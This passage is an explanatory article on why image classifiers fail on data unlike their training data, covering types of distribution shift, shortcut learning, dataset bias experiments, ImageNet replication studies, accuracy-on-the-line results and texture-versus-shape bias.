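# Why neural networks fail on data unlike their training data, and how far shallow pattern-matching explains it

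## What does it mean to fail on unfamiliar data?

A neural network is a computer program that uses many adjustable settings, called parameters, to turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as the word "cow". Engineers collect examples with the right answers attached, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters until the outputs mostly match those answers, so nobody has to write the rule connecting inputs to outputs. Engineers usually then test the network on new examples from the same source, and networks often score very high. The same networks can do much worse when the examples come from somewhere else, such as another hospital or a different style of picture. Researchers call this a failure of out-of-distribution generalisation, where "distribution" means the source of the examples and how often it yields each kind.

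### What training minimises, and what a held-out test measures

Suppose there are $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with a correct label $y_i$. A loss function $\ell$ gives a number for how wrong the network $f$ is on one example. Training tries to make the average of these numbers small:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

In practice, training computes the loss on a small batch of examples, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats with the next batch. Statisticians call the average loss over the training examples the empirical risk. Engineers use it as a substitute for what they want to lower, the expected loss over everything the data source could produce.

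The formula has no term for how the network reaches its answers, so any regularity that lowers the average is as good as any other. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) identifies this as the method's core weakness, because training exploits every correlation in the pooled data, whether or not it will hold elsewhere.

A network with enough parameters could also do well on its training examples by memorising them. To catch this, developers set aside a random sample of the data before training and measure the network's error on it. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that if the network does not depend on the held-out sample, its average error there is an unbiased estimate of its error on new examples from the same distribution, because any new example could just as easily have landed in the sample.

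A random split of one photograph collection puts the same cameras, photographers and pastures in both the training set and the held-out set. If the collection contains a regularity that has nothing to do with the task, the regularity holds in both sets, and relying on it doesn't lower a network's held-out score. That score is therefore an in-distribution score, which measures performance on data from the same source, collected in the same way. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ systematically from the training data, and a good in-distribution score doesn't guarantee a good result on it.

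### Three kinds of distribution shift

The joint probability of input $x$ and label $y$ factors in two ways: $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$. A distribution shift is any change in this joint probability between training and use. The three standard kinds differ in which factor changes. The examples here come from *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning.

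- **Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs, $P(x)$, while $P(y \mid x)$ stays fixed. A network trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat.
- **Label shift** is a change in the label frequencies, $P(y)$, while $P(x \mid y)$ stays fixed. A disease becomes more common, but the people who have it show the same symptoms as before.
- **Concept shift** is a change in the relation itself, $P(y \mid x)$. The same soft drink goes by different names in different parts of the United States, so a translation system that is right in one region is wrong in another.

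Concept shift, a change in how inputs relate to labels, has no general remedy. In the textbook's extreme case, the pictures stay the same but every "cat" label becomes "dog", so the new pictures alone could not reveal the change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) makes the same point about learning from examples in general, that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind. A failure therefore counts against a network only if some rule that was learnable in principle would still have worked after the shift.

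Covariate shift is easier to correct. Given unlabelled examples from the new source, an engineer can weight each training example by the ratio $p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$, so that the examples most typical of the new source count most in training. The correction fails where $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ is zero, because there are no examples to weight, as when the training set contains no cows on beaches.

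### Four sets of decision rules

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the field its usual vocabulary for these failures and illustrated them with a toy experiment. The researchers trained a small three-layer, fully connected network (every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next) to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance on pictures where position no longer indicated the category. It had learned to classify the pictures by the object's position, without using its shape.

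The paper sorts the rules a network might implement into four sets, each contained in the one before:

1. All possible rules, useless ones included. "Answer *star* if any pixel is white" belongs here, since moons have white pixels too.
2. Rules that give the right answers on the training data. Some of these fail on held-out pictures from the same source, which is the familiar problem of overfitting.
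3. Rules that also give the right answers on in-distribution test data. For stars and moons there are at least three: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, because the moons are smaller.
4. The intended rule, which here is to go by shape, and which keeps working when objects move or change size.

A shortcut is a rule that passes the in-distribution test and fails out of distribution. Classifying objects by pixel count is one example, and classifying them by location is another. The pixel-count rule fails when the objects' sizes are randomised, and the location rule fails when the objects are moved. A network that relies on a shortcut does generalise, but in a way its designers did not want. If it uses the location rule, for instance, it labels anything at the top right a star.

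The network may not have made a mistake. *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version of the paper published in The Gradient, points out that location and shape fit the training data equally well, so there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape. People prefer shape because they already expect it to matter. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, makes a similar point about sorting birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The background is a distraction if the task is to sort them by their bodies, but it is the relevant feature if the task is to sort them by habitat, even though the pictures and labels could be identical in both cases.

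The survey also separates two origins for such regularities. Some exist in the world, such as the tendency of waterbirds to spend more time near water. Others come from how someone gathered the data. For example, a signature might appear only on pictures of waterbirds because the one photographer who signs his work photographed nothing else. The signature is a clear case of dataset bias, since it has nothing to do with the task. More careful collection would remove it, but the link between waterbirds and water would remain unless the collectors deliberately looked for waterbirds in odd places.

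Shortcut learning still has no unified formal definition, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026). *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers a usable condition, under which a feature is spurious if, once the core features are known, it carries extra information about the label during training but none in deployment. Under both this condition and the 2020 taxonomy, whether a rule is a shortcut depends on which data it is supposed to work on.

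### Cows and grass

An ordinary training set can favour the wrong rule. Suppose half the photographs in a set show cows and half show other animals. Cows stand on grass in 95% of their photographs, and the other animals stand off grass in 95% of theirs. A rule that labels every animal on grass a cow is therefore right 95% of the time on this set. A rule based only on the animal's shape is right 90% of the time whatever the background, because some animals are half-hidden or far away.

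| Where the animals stand | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| As in training (95% in the usual place) | 95% | 90% |
| Background unrelated to the animal (50%) | 50% | 90% |
| Pattern reversed (5% in the usual place) | 5% | 90% |

The background rule's accuracy equals the share of animals that stand in their usual place. It is the better rule as long as that share stays above 90%, and it would score higher on an in-distribution test.

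With these numbers, and assuming the two rules make their errors independently, a network can't do better on the training source by using both cues than by using the background alone. Out of 1,000 training photographs, the rules disagree on 140, and in those the background is right 95 times and the shape 45 times. The background is the better bet whenever the cues conflict, so the most accurate rule that uses both gives the same answers as the background rule. A network that learned it would be doing exactly what it was trained to do.

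The average also hides the fact that, even on the training source, the background rule is wrong about every cow that stands off grass. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, is 0%, compared with 90% for the shape rule. A developer who thought to score that subgroup separately would find the problem without any new data. This would not have worked in the stars-and-moons experiment, because the training source contained no exceptions.

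The Waterbirds dataset, described in *Just Train Twice* (2021), follows nearly this plan. It consists of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of water or land. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land; in the test set, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) notes that the proportions of the two kinds of bird also differ between training and test, so Waterbirds probably combines covariate shift with label shift, which often occur together in real data.

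The calculation depends on shape being the less reliable cue, which is not always true. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) notes that earlier theory could explain why networks rely on the background when the intended feature is only partly informative, as shape is here. It also reports that networks rely on the background even when the intended feature predicts the label perfectly. The 95-against-90 arithmetic cannot explain that, so there must be another cause.

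### Two senses of "shallow"

People often describe these failures as shallow pattern-matching, but "shallow" can mean two things. A rule can be shallow because it uses superficial features, such as grass or the position of a star, that happen to accompany the right answer. It can also be shallow because it takes few steps of computation, whatever features it uses.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, describe a method that takes few steps but doesn't rely on superficial features. The task is parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The obvious method keeps a single bit, flips it at each 1, and needs as many sequential steps as the string has symbols. A Transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, passes all the symbols at once through a fixed number of layers. It can add up the 1s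 in parallel and then check whether the total is odd, which takes very few steps and can be exactly right. Liu and colleagues call this a shortcut too, but "shallow routine" avoids confusion with shortcuts like the grass rule.

The two senses of "shallow" can overlap in practice. When Liu and colleagues tested trained Transformers on strings with a different proportion of ones from the training strings, accuracy fell. Their explanation is that the networks used the right features, but in the last step had learned which totals are odd only for totals common in training. But a superficial rule need not be a short computation. Recognising which hospital produced a scan may take as much processing as recognising a disease in it. So evidence that a network relies on superficial features is not, by itself, evidence that it had too little computation available.

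### Three possible causes

When a network fails out of distribution, at least three explanations are open, and they predict different things.

The training data may not determine the intended rule. In the stars-and-moons pictures, location and shape were equally good cues, and the cow photographs favoured the background over the intended rule. If this explanation is right, the remedy is different data, especially examples in which the cues conflict. Networks with equal in-distribution scores should also disagree with each other once the data shift. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that D'Amour and colleagues found such disagreement across many areas of machine learning.

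Alternatively, the data may contain enough to single out the intended rule, but the network learns an easier one, a tendency known as simplicity bias. How easy a rule is to learn depends on more than the data. Geirhos and colleagues mention that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, could not have learned the location shortcut. If simplicity bias is the cause, changing the architecture, loss function or optimiser should change which rule the network learns, even with the same data, and longer training might too.

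The last possibility is that the network cannot compute the general rule in the steps it has. Liu and colleagues prove, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that for some tasks that require tracking a changing state, no Transformer with a fixed number of layers and reasonable width can handle long enough inputs. Better data or longer training would not help in these cases, but more layers or more steps per answer might.

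The idea that networks fall back on fast, shallow routines because they lack computation draws on the last two of these explanations. A network with too little training compute could stop at a shallow rule before finding the general one, and a network with too few steps per answer could be unable to run the general rule at all. Neither applies to the cow photographs, because the background rule is already the most accurate one available in that training data. A larger network trained for longer would only rely on it more.

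## How much accuracy do image classifiers lose on new images?

Real image collections contain misleading regularities like the one in the last section's cow example, even when the people who build them try to avoid them. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, demonstrated this with a game called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 images from each of twelve well-known collections and trained a classifier to tell which collection an image came from. If all twelve were fair samples of the visual world, the classifier could only guess and would be right one time in twelve, or about 8%. On new images it was right 39% of the time, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training examples.

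Some of this is unsurprising, since the collections had different aims, and some held mostly city streets while others held countryside. So Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cars, cropped from images in five collections. The classifier identified the right collection 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The most recognisable Caltech-101 cars were in side view, many of ImageNet's were racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe. The classifier was a support vector machine, an older method that separates categories using image measurements that engineers design. Dataset bias is in the data, so methods other than neural networks can learn it too.

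To measure how much the bias hurts performance, they trained a classifier on each of six collections to identify pictures with cars, then tested each classifier on all six. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the classifier ranks pictures with cars above pictures without them.

| Trained on | Score on its own test images | Average score on the other five | Drop |
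|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 73% |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 | 61% |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 40% |
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 30% |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 | 28% |
| PASCAL VOC | 35.2 | 32.6 | 7% |

The last column is hard to interpret because some test sets are easier than others. Caltech-101's pictures are easy, so a classifier trained on them scores very high there and its score can drop more on other collections. The classifier trained on LabelMe scored higher on Caltech-101's cars (43.6) than on LabelMe's own. When the task was finding people instead of cars, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored higher on the other collections (33.9) than on ImageNet (20.7), so its drop is negative.

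Comparing different classifiers on the same test images is fairer. On ImageNet's pictures of people, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 and the ones trained on other collections averaged 13.1. On each of the other five collections, the classifier trained on that collection also scored higher than the average of those trained elsewhere, for both cars and people. So training on a different collection reduced accuracy, though by less than the 73% figure for Caltech-101 might suggest.

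Torralba and Efros suspected several causes. Collectors favour certain kinds of scene, photographers frame objects in similar ways, and labellers disagree about where one category ends and another begins. They also suspected that the pictures without the object play a part. A car detector learns to separate cars from whatever else its collection contains, just as the grass rule for cows worked only because the other animals were not on grass. To test this, they ran each detector on cars and people from its own collection, but drew the pictures without those objects from all six collections. Performance fell by about 20% for SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL VOC.

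### The same game with web-scale datasets

Over the next decade, researchers built much larger collections, hoping that size and variety would reduce the bias. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) tested whether a network could tell which of three collections an image came from: YFCC (100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr), CC (12 million captioned images from the internet) or DataComp (a billion captioned images from a public crawl of the web). A modern convolutional network trained on a million images from each identified the right source for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers with a machine-learning background averaged 45.4%, although they could browse labelled training images for as long as they liked.

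The result did not depend much on the choice of network or datasets. AlexNet, a design from 2012, reached 77.8% accuracy. A network with 7,000 parameters, compared with 27 million in the standard one, reached 72.4%, so telling the sources apart does not take a large network. Liu and He also tested all twenty combinations of three datasets from a set of six. Accuracy was above 62% in every case and above 80% in sixteen.

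Traces of file compression or image size don't seem to explain the network's accuracy. When Liu and He trained and tested new networks on deliberately degraded images, accuracy was still 78.1% after heavy blurring and 68.4% after they shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels. Memorising which image belonged to which set doesn't seem to explain it either. When they made three fake "datasets" by sampling from YFCC alone, a network could memorise a small training set perfectly but got only about 33% on new images. With the real datasets, training on more images improved accuracy on new ones, as expected when there is a pattern to learn.

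Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, looked for the pattern by removing most of the information from the images in various ways, training a new model on what remained, and measuring how well it could still identify the source. They used shorter training runs than Liu and He, so their baseline accuracy on unaltered images is lower, at 82.0%.

| What the model receives | Accuracy |
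|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel from the camera | 73.1% |
| Map of which kind of object each pixel belongs to | 69.8% |
| One-sentence machine-written caption | 63.8% |
| All the pixels, in random order | 52.2% |
| One average colour for the whole image | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

These figures can't be added up into shares of the bias because they overlap. For example, a caption and an outline can both reveal that a picture shows a street. But the figures do rule out a single hidden cue as the explanation. The datasets differ in what they show, how they show it and even how bright it is. YFCC's images are darker and include more outdoor scenes and groups of people. DataComp has many products and graphics on plain backgrounds, and the fewest different objects per image. Zeng and colleagues trace some of this to how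 people gathered the data. Flickr users upload personal photographs, while DataComp's makers kept web images that resembled ImageNet's, which tend to show a single object.

A network trained to identify which dataset an image came from learns the regularities that distinguish the datasets. The same regularities are present when a network is trained to recognise dogs, but training encourages their use only if they help with that task. Liu and He also tested whether networks do worse on datasets they weren't trained on. Their six datasets share no labels, so they trained networks on each one to recognise altered copies of the same image, then compared the loss on all six. On every dataset, the network trained on that dataset had the lowest loss. This is the kind of mismatch Torralba and Efros found, but the loss on this substitute task can't be converted into a number of misrecognised dogs.

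### Building the same test set twice

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt two standard test sets and ran existing models on both the original and new versions. This should have been much easier for the classifiers than moving between collections made by different people for different purposes. The test sets were CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has photographs in a thousand. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new pictures from the larger collection that the originals came from. For ImageNet, they drew 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, uploaded in roughly the same period as the originals, and paid online workers to check them with nearly the same instructions.

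| Test set and model | Original | New | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, early convolutional network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

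Across all models, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues estimated that the ImageNet drop equaled about five years of progress.

They split the drop into three parts. Write $A_S$ for a model's accuracy on the original test set and $A_{S'}$ for its accuracy on the new one, and write $A_D$ and $A_{D'}$ for the accuracies it would have on unlimited images from the two sources. Then

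$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_D)}_{\text{reuse of the test set}} + \underbrace{(A_D - A_{D'})}_{\text{distribution shift}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{chance}}$$

Chance explains little of the loss, since with 10,000 images it moves a score by about one point either way. The popular explanation was reuse of the test set, because researchers had spent almost a decade adjusting their designs to score well on its images.

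Recht and colleagues found that later models gained more accuracy on the new images than on the old ones. If reuse of the old test set had caused the drop in accuracy, later models should have gained less on the new images, because part of their progress would have been limited to the old ones. On CIFAR-10, new accuracy was roughly 1.69 times original accuracy minus 72.7 points, and on ImageNet it was 1.11 times original accuracy minus 20.2 points. Each point gained on the old test set came with about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concede that test-set reuse could still have caused a drop of about the same size for every model, since that would not change the slope.

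Recht and colleagues read a slope above 1 as a sign that better models are more robust, but that reading depends on the scale used for accuracy. Although the best CIFAR-10 model lost only 2.9 points, its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the random-features model's error rate less than doubled. Recht and colleagues found a tidier relationship when they converted each accuracy with the probit function, $\Phi^{-1}$. It gives the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve at which that share of the curve lies to the left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale, the best CIFAR-10 model and the random-features model both lost 0.45. The argument against overfitting still holds, because overfitting should have made the heavily tuned models lose more than the others.

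A constant loss on this scale is what one would expect if the new images were simply a bit harder. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which each image has a difficulty $\tau$, each classifier has a skill $s$, and the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, a classifier's probit accuracy comes out as

$$\Phi^{-1}(A) = \frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}$$

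Raising the average difficulty $\mu$ lowers this number by the same amount for every classifier, whatever its skill. They offer this only as an illustration, but it raises the possibility that the drop came from how they chose the images.

### How much of the ImageNet drop was real?

Recht and colleagues chose images for their new ImageNet test sets by selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that an image showed the object in question. Images with a high selection frequency are usually clear and typical. The researchers built one set to match the original test set's selection frequencies and, for comparison, two others from clearer images. All three sets consisted of correctly labelled Flickr photographs. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the matched set than on the original test set, but 2.1 points higher on the set of images with the highest selection frequencies.

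Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching was slightly biased. About ten workers judged each image, so the recorded selection frequency (the share who approved it) was a noisy estimate of the true one. If seven of ten workers approve an ImageNet image, its true frequency is probably higher than 70%, because ImageNet's makers had already thrown out most of the unclear pictures. If the image comes from the unfiltered Flickr pool, where unclear pictures are common, its true frequency is more likely to be lower. Matching images by recorded frequency therefore made the new test set harder than ImageNet.

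In their simplified model, with ten workers per image and one plausible choice of curves, the "matched" set behaves like a mixture of 71% images of ImageNet quality and 29% images from the unfiltered pool. More workers would reduce the unfiltered share, but no finite number would remove it.

To check the real data, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, compared with 71% and 73% in the first study. They then estimated how accurate the classifiers would be if the new images had the same true selection frequencies as the originals. Simple reweighting reduced the accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard correction for the noise that remained even with 40 workers reduced it to 4.6, and a fuller statistical model of the noise reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5.

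About 8 of the 11.7 points lost on ImageNet probably came from images that people also found less clear. This makes the result much weaker evidence of shortcut learning, because a classifier that used the intended rule would also lose accuracy on blurry or ambiguous pictures. The same correction doesn't apply to CIFAR-10, where two of the researchers chose the new images themselves instead of matching scores from online workers. People do about equally well on the old and new CIFAR-10 images, so the new ones seem to be harder for the models in particular.

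### Larger shifts

Other test sets are deliberately unlike the training data. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues collected photographs with random backgrounds, rotations and camera angles. In most image collections, these are predictably related to the object, and a model can exploit that. Object recognition systems of the time performed 40–45% worse on *ObjectNet* than on other benchmarks. This drop is far larger than the one on the ImageNet rebuild, and it fits the idea that the systems relied on familiar backgrounds and poses. But an unusual pose may also make an object harder to recognise for a system that uses only its shape, and the overall figure doesn't separate the two effects.

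Accuracy also falls under shifts that arise in practice, such as a new hospital, a new wildlife camera or a later year, which deliberately odd photographs might not represent. *WILDS* (2020) collects ten datasets with shifts of this kind. Models trained in the standard way were substantially less accurate out of distribution on all ten, and the methods then available for handling distribution shift did not close the gap.

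In Camelyon17, the hospital dataset, a network decides whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour. The out-of-distribution images come from a hospital that contributed no training data, and hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models on this dataset in *Accuracy on the Line*. Among those with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than chance, to about 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. A developer therefore couldn't tell from in-distribution scores alone which of these models would work at the new hospital.

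This matches the first section's prediction that if the training data do not determine the rule, equally good networks should perform differently once the data shift. Miller and colleagues suggest that the similarity of patches from the same slide also contributes, because a test set with thousands of them may contain far fewer independent examples than it seems to. When they imitated this in CIFAR-10 by filling a test set with altered copies of a few images, out-of-distribution scores became more erratic there too.

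### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern deep networks, and compared each one's accuracy in and out of distribution. On the probit scale, most of the comparisons gave a straight line, but Camelyon17 was an exception. The team measured the fit with $R^2$, which is 1 when one accuracy determines the other exactly and 0 when it doesn't help predict the other.

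| Shift | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to the rebuilt ImageNet | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, later years and worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 with random noise added to the pixels | 0.44 |

The satellite and wildlife datasets are both part of *WILDS*. On the wildlife camera data, the fit is loose for models trained from scratch, though Miller and colleagues count it as a success.

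The lines lie below the diagonal, so models do lose accuracy. Changing a network's size or training settings moved it along the CIFAR-10 line but hardly ever off it. Miller and colleagues found that networks also stayed on the line after every pass through the training data, and when trained on anywhere from 1% to 80% of the images. These results bear on the idea that networks rely on shallow rules because they have had too little training. If a network replaced a shortcut with a general rule during training, its out-of-distribution accuracy should rise faster than its in-distribution accuracy from then on. The tests showed no such change, but a rebuilt test set is a poor place to look for it, since most of the regularities in the original pictures probably hold in the new ones too.

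Miller and colleagues offer a mathematical account of when to expect a line. Each image is a list of $d$ numbers. The two categories are clouds of points centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with spread $\sigma$ in every direction, and the classifier separates them with a flat boundary. A distribution shift moves the centre to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$ and changes the spread to $\gamma\sigma$, where $\Delta$ is a direction picked at random. They prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

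$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{old}})\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

The right-hand side shrinks as $d$ grows, so with enough dimensions the new accuracy depends only on the old accuracy and the ratio $\alpha/\gamma$. If the ratio is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy drops to about 88%, and one with 99% drops to about 95%. This happens because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to whichever direction the classifier uses. The random part of the shift therefore has little effect on any one classifier, and the rest of the shift affects them all in the same way.

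The theorem is not useful when the shift depends on what the classifiers have learned, because it assumes the two are unrelated. Moving the cows off the grass breaks this assumption, since it changes the background that a grass-based classifier relies on. Miller and colleagues note that when someone picks the shift with knowledge of the models, the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can be far from linear. If some networks learned to recognize cows by background and others by shape, the ones with better in-distribution scores would do worse out of distribution.

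The theorem also assumes that the spread is the same in every direction, or at least keeps its shape. Adding equal noise to every pixel of CIFAR-10 breaks that assumption, and $R^2$ was only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues instead added noise that varied in the same pattern as the images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93, as their theory predicts.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that noisy labels can make the relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data almost inverse. This can happen when models memorise wrongly labelled training examples and the data contain nuisance features that have no bearing on the label. Larger scale can make it worse. A network that has memorised wrong labels may lose little accuracy on familiar data and a lot elsewhere.

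Even a close linear fit between accuracy on the original and new images can hide a failure, because both accuracies are averages. Suppose the new photographs come from a region where 98% of animals stand in their usual place. A network that uses the background rule would score 98% there, up from 95%, and look robust, but it would still misclassify every cow that isn't on grass. Accuracy on both sets can rise together across many models even if they all fail on the same small group of images.

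### CLIP and its training data

A model well above the line would be more interesting than one further up it, because it would be more robust than its in-distribution accuracy predicts. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web, became the best-known candidate. It can classify images into categories it was never specifically trained on. A user writes a short description of each category, and the model picks the one that best fits the image.

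When Miller and colleagues tested two CLIP models on CIFAR-10 in this way, both were only slightly above the line. Networks trained on ImageNet did better by this measure, as their accuracies on the old and new CIFAR-10 images were closer together than CLIP's. Miller and colleagues could test these networks on CIFAR-10 without further training because its categories also occur in ImageNet. The ImageNet networks had never learned from captions, so training on captions isn't necessary for the effect.

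Neither kind of model was fitted to CIFAR-10, so neither could have picked up regularities peculiar to its training pictures. They therefore had less accuracy to lose when those regularities weakened. Evidence from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing network on data for a specific task, supports this explanation. After Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose on both test sets, but the networks returned to the ordinary line.

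The effect of earlier training on other data did not always disappear like this. On the wildlife photographs, fine-tuned ImageNet networks followed a different line from networks trained from scratch, though on the satellite images both followed the same line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps when a new wildlife camera has an unfamiliar view but not with satellite images, which are always taken from straight above. If they are right, the benefit of earlier training depends on whether its data covers the way in which the new images differ. This is consistent with their theorem, which holds only for classifiers that are independent of the direction of the shift, because other training data can contain information about that direction.

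A high score for a model trained on the web is difficult to interpret. Sketches, odd camera angles and cows on beaches are out-of-distribution for a network trained on a tidy set of photographs. A large enough sample of the web contains many of each, so the same test may be close to in-distribution for CLIP. CLIP could do well because varied data led it to learn rules that hold more widely, or because its training data included pictures much like those in the test. Scores alone can't show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers have to remove the test-like pictures from the training data, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy is left.

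### What a drop does not reveal

The drops in this section range from 3 points to more than 40, but the size of a drop is not a reliable indication of its cause. Most of the 11.7-point drop on the rebuilt ImageNet probably came from images that people also found less clear. The variation in accuracy between models on Camelyon17 is hard to explain by image difficulty alone, because some models did as well at the new hospital as at the old ones. This means at least one learnable rule worked in both places, but many networks had learned a different one.

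Even there, the accuracy figures don't show what rule the failing networks had learned, or whether applying it took few steps of computation or many. The networks might have relied on the colour of the stain, a superficial cue, or on the right features of the tissue with a threshold that suited the old scanners. The 7,000-parameter network that could distinguish YFCC from DataComp shows that detecting dataset regularities can take little computation, but it doesn't show that object classifiers use them for that reason.

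Two image collections differ in lighting, viewpoint, background and choice of objects all at once, so comparing a network's accuracy on them doesn't show which of these it depends on. Finding out requires changing one and keeping the rest fixed, for instance by pasting the same cow onto a beach.

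## What do image classifiers rely on instead of the object?

Pasting a cow onto a beach puts its shape and its background in conflict, which shows which cue the network follows. Researchers can also remove a cue, for instance by painting out the grass, and measure how much accuracy drops to see whether the network can do without it. Or they can change how often cows stand on grass in the training set and train a new network, which shows whether a regularity in the data caused the reliance on background. These tests can give different answers about the same network, which partly explains a long dispute over whether classifiers rely more on texture or shape.

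### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested networks and people on images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 textures, in 16 categories, using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. All four networks in the main test had already classified the original objects and textures correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 category icons.

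The shape bias is $n_s/(n_s+n_t)$, where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ is the number that match the texture. It leaves out answers that match neither.

| Who classified the images | Chose shape | Chose texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

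ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, labelled a picture of a cat with elephant-skin texture as an Indian elephant. Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ImageNet itself was responsible, because small patches of an image are often enough to classify it. A modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches 9 pixels wide, and not their arrangement, still had the right category among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary version.

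Repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting makes texture useless as a cue. When trained on the repainted pictures, the 9-pixel network reached only 10.0% accuracy on new ones, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. On the conflict images, this ResNet-50 chose shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the ResNet-50 trained on the original pictures. Both have the same architecture, so the original network's preference for texture can't have come from an inability to compute shape.

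The network trained only on restyled pictures got 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet pictures right on its first guess, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones raised accuracy to 76.7%. The network trained only on restyled pictures coped better than the standard one with almost every distortion the team tried, such as added noise, but did worse on blurred images.

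### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the conflict images favoured texture. The transferred "texture" also included colour and pieces of outline, and it covered the background as well as the object. They add that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

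An earlier experiment, described in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), turned the background of the conflict images white and then gradually restored it. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the background returned.

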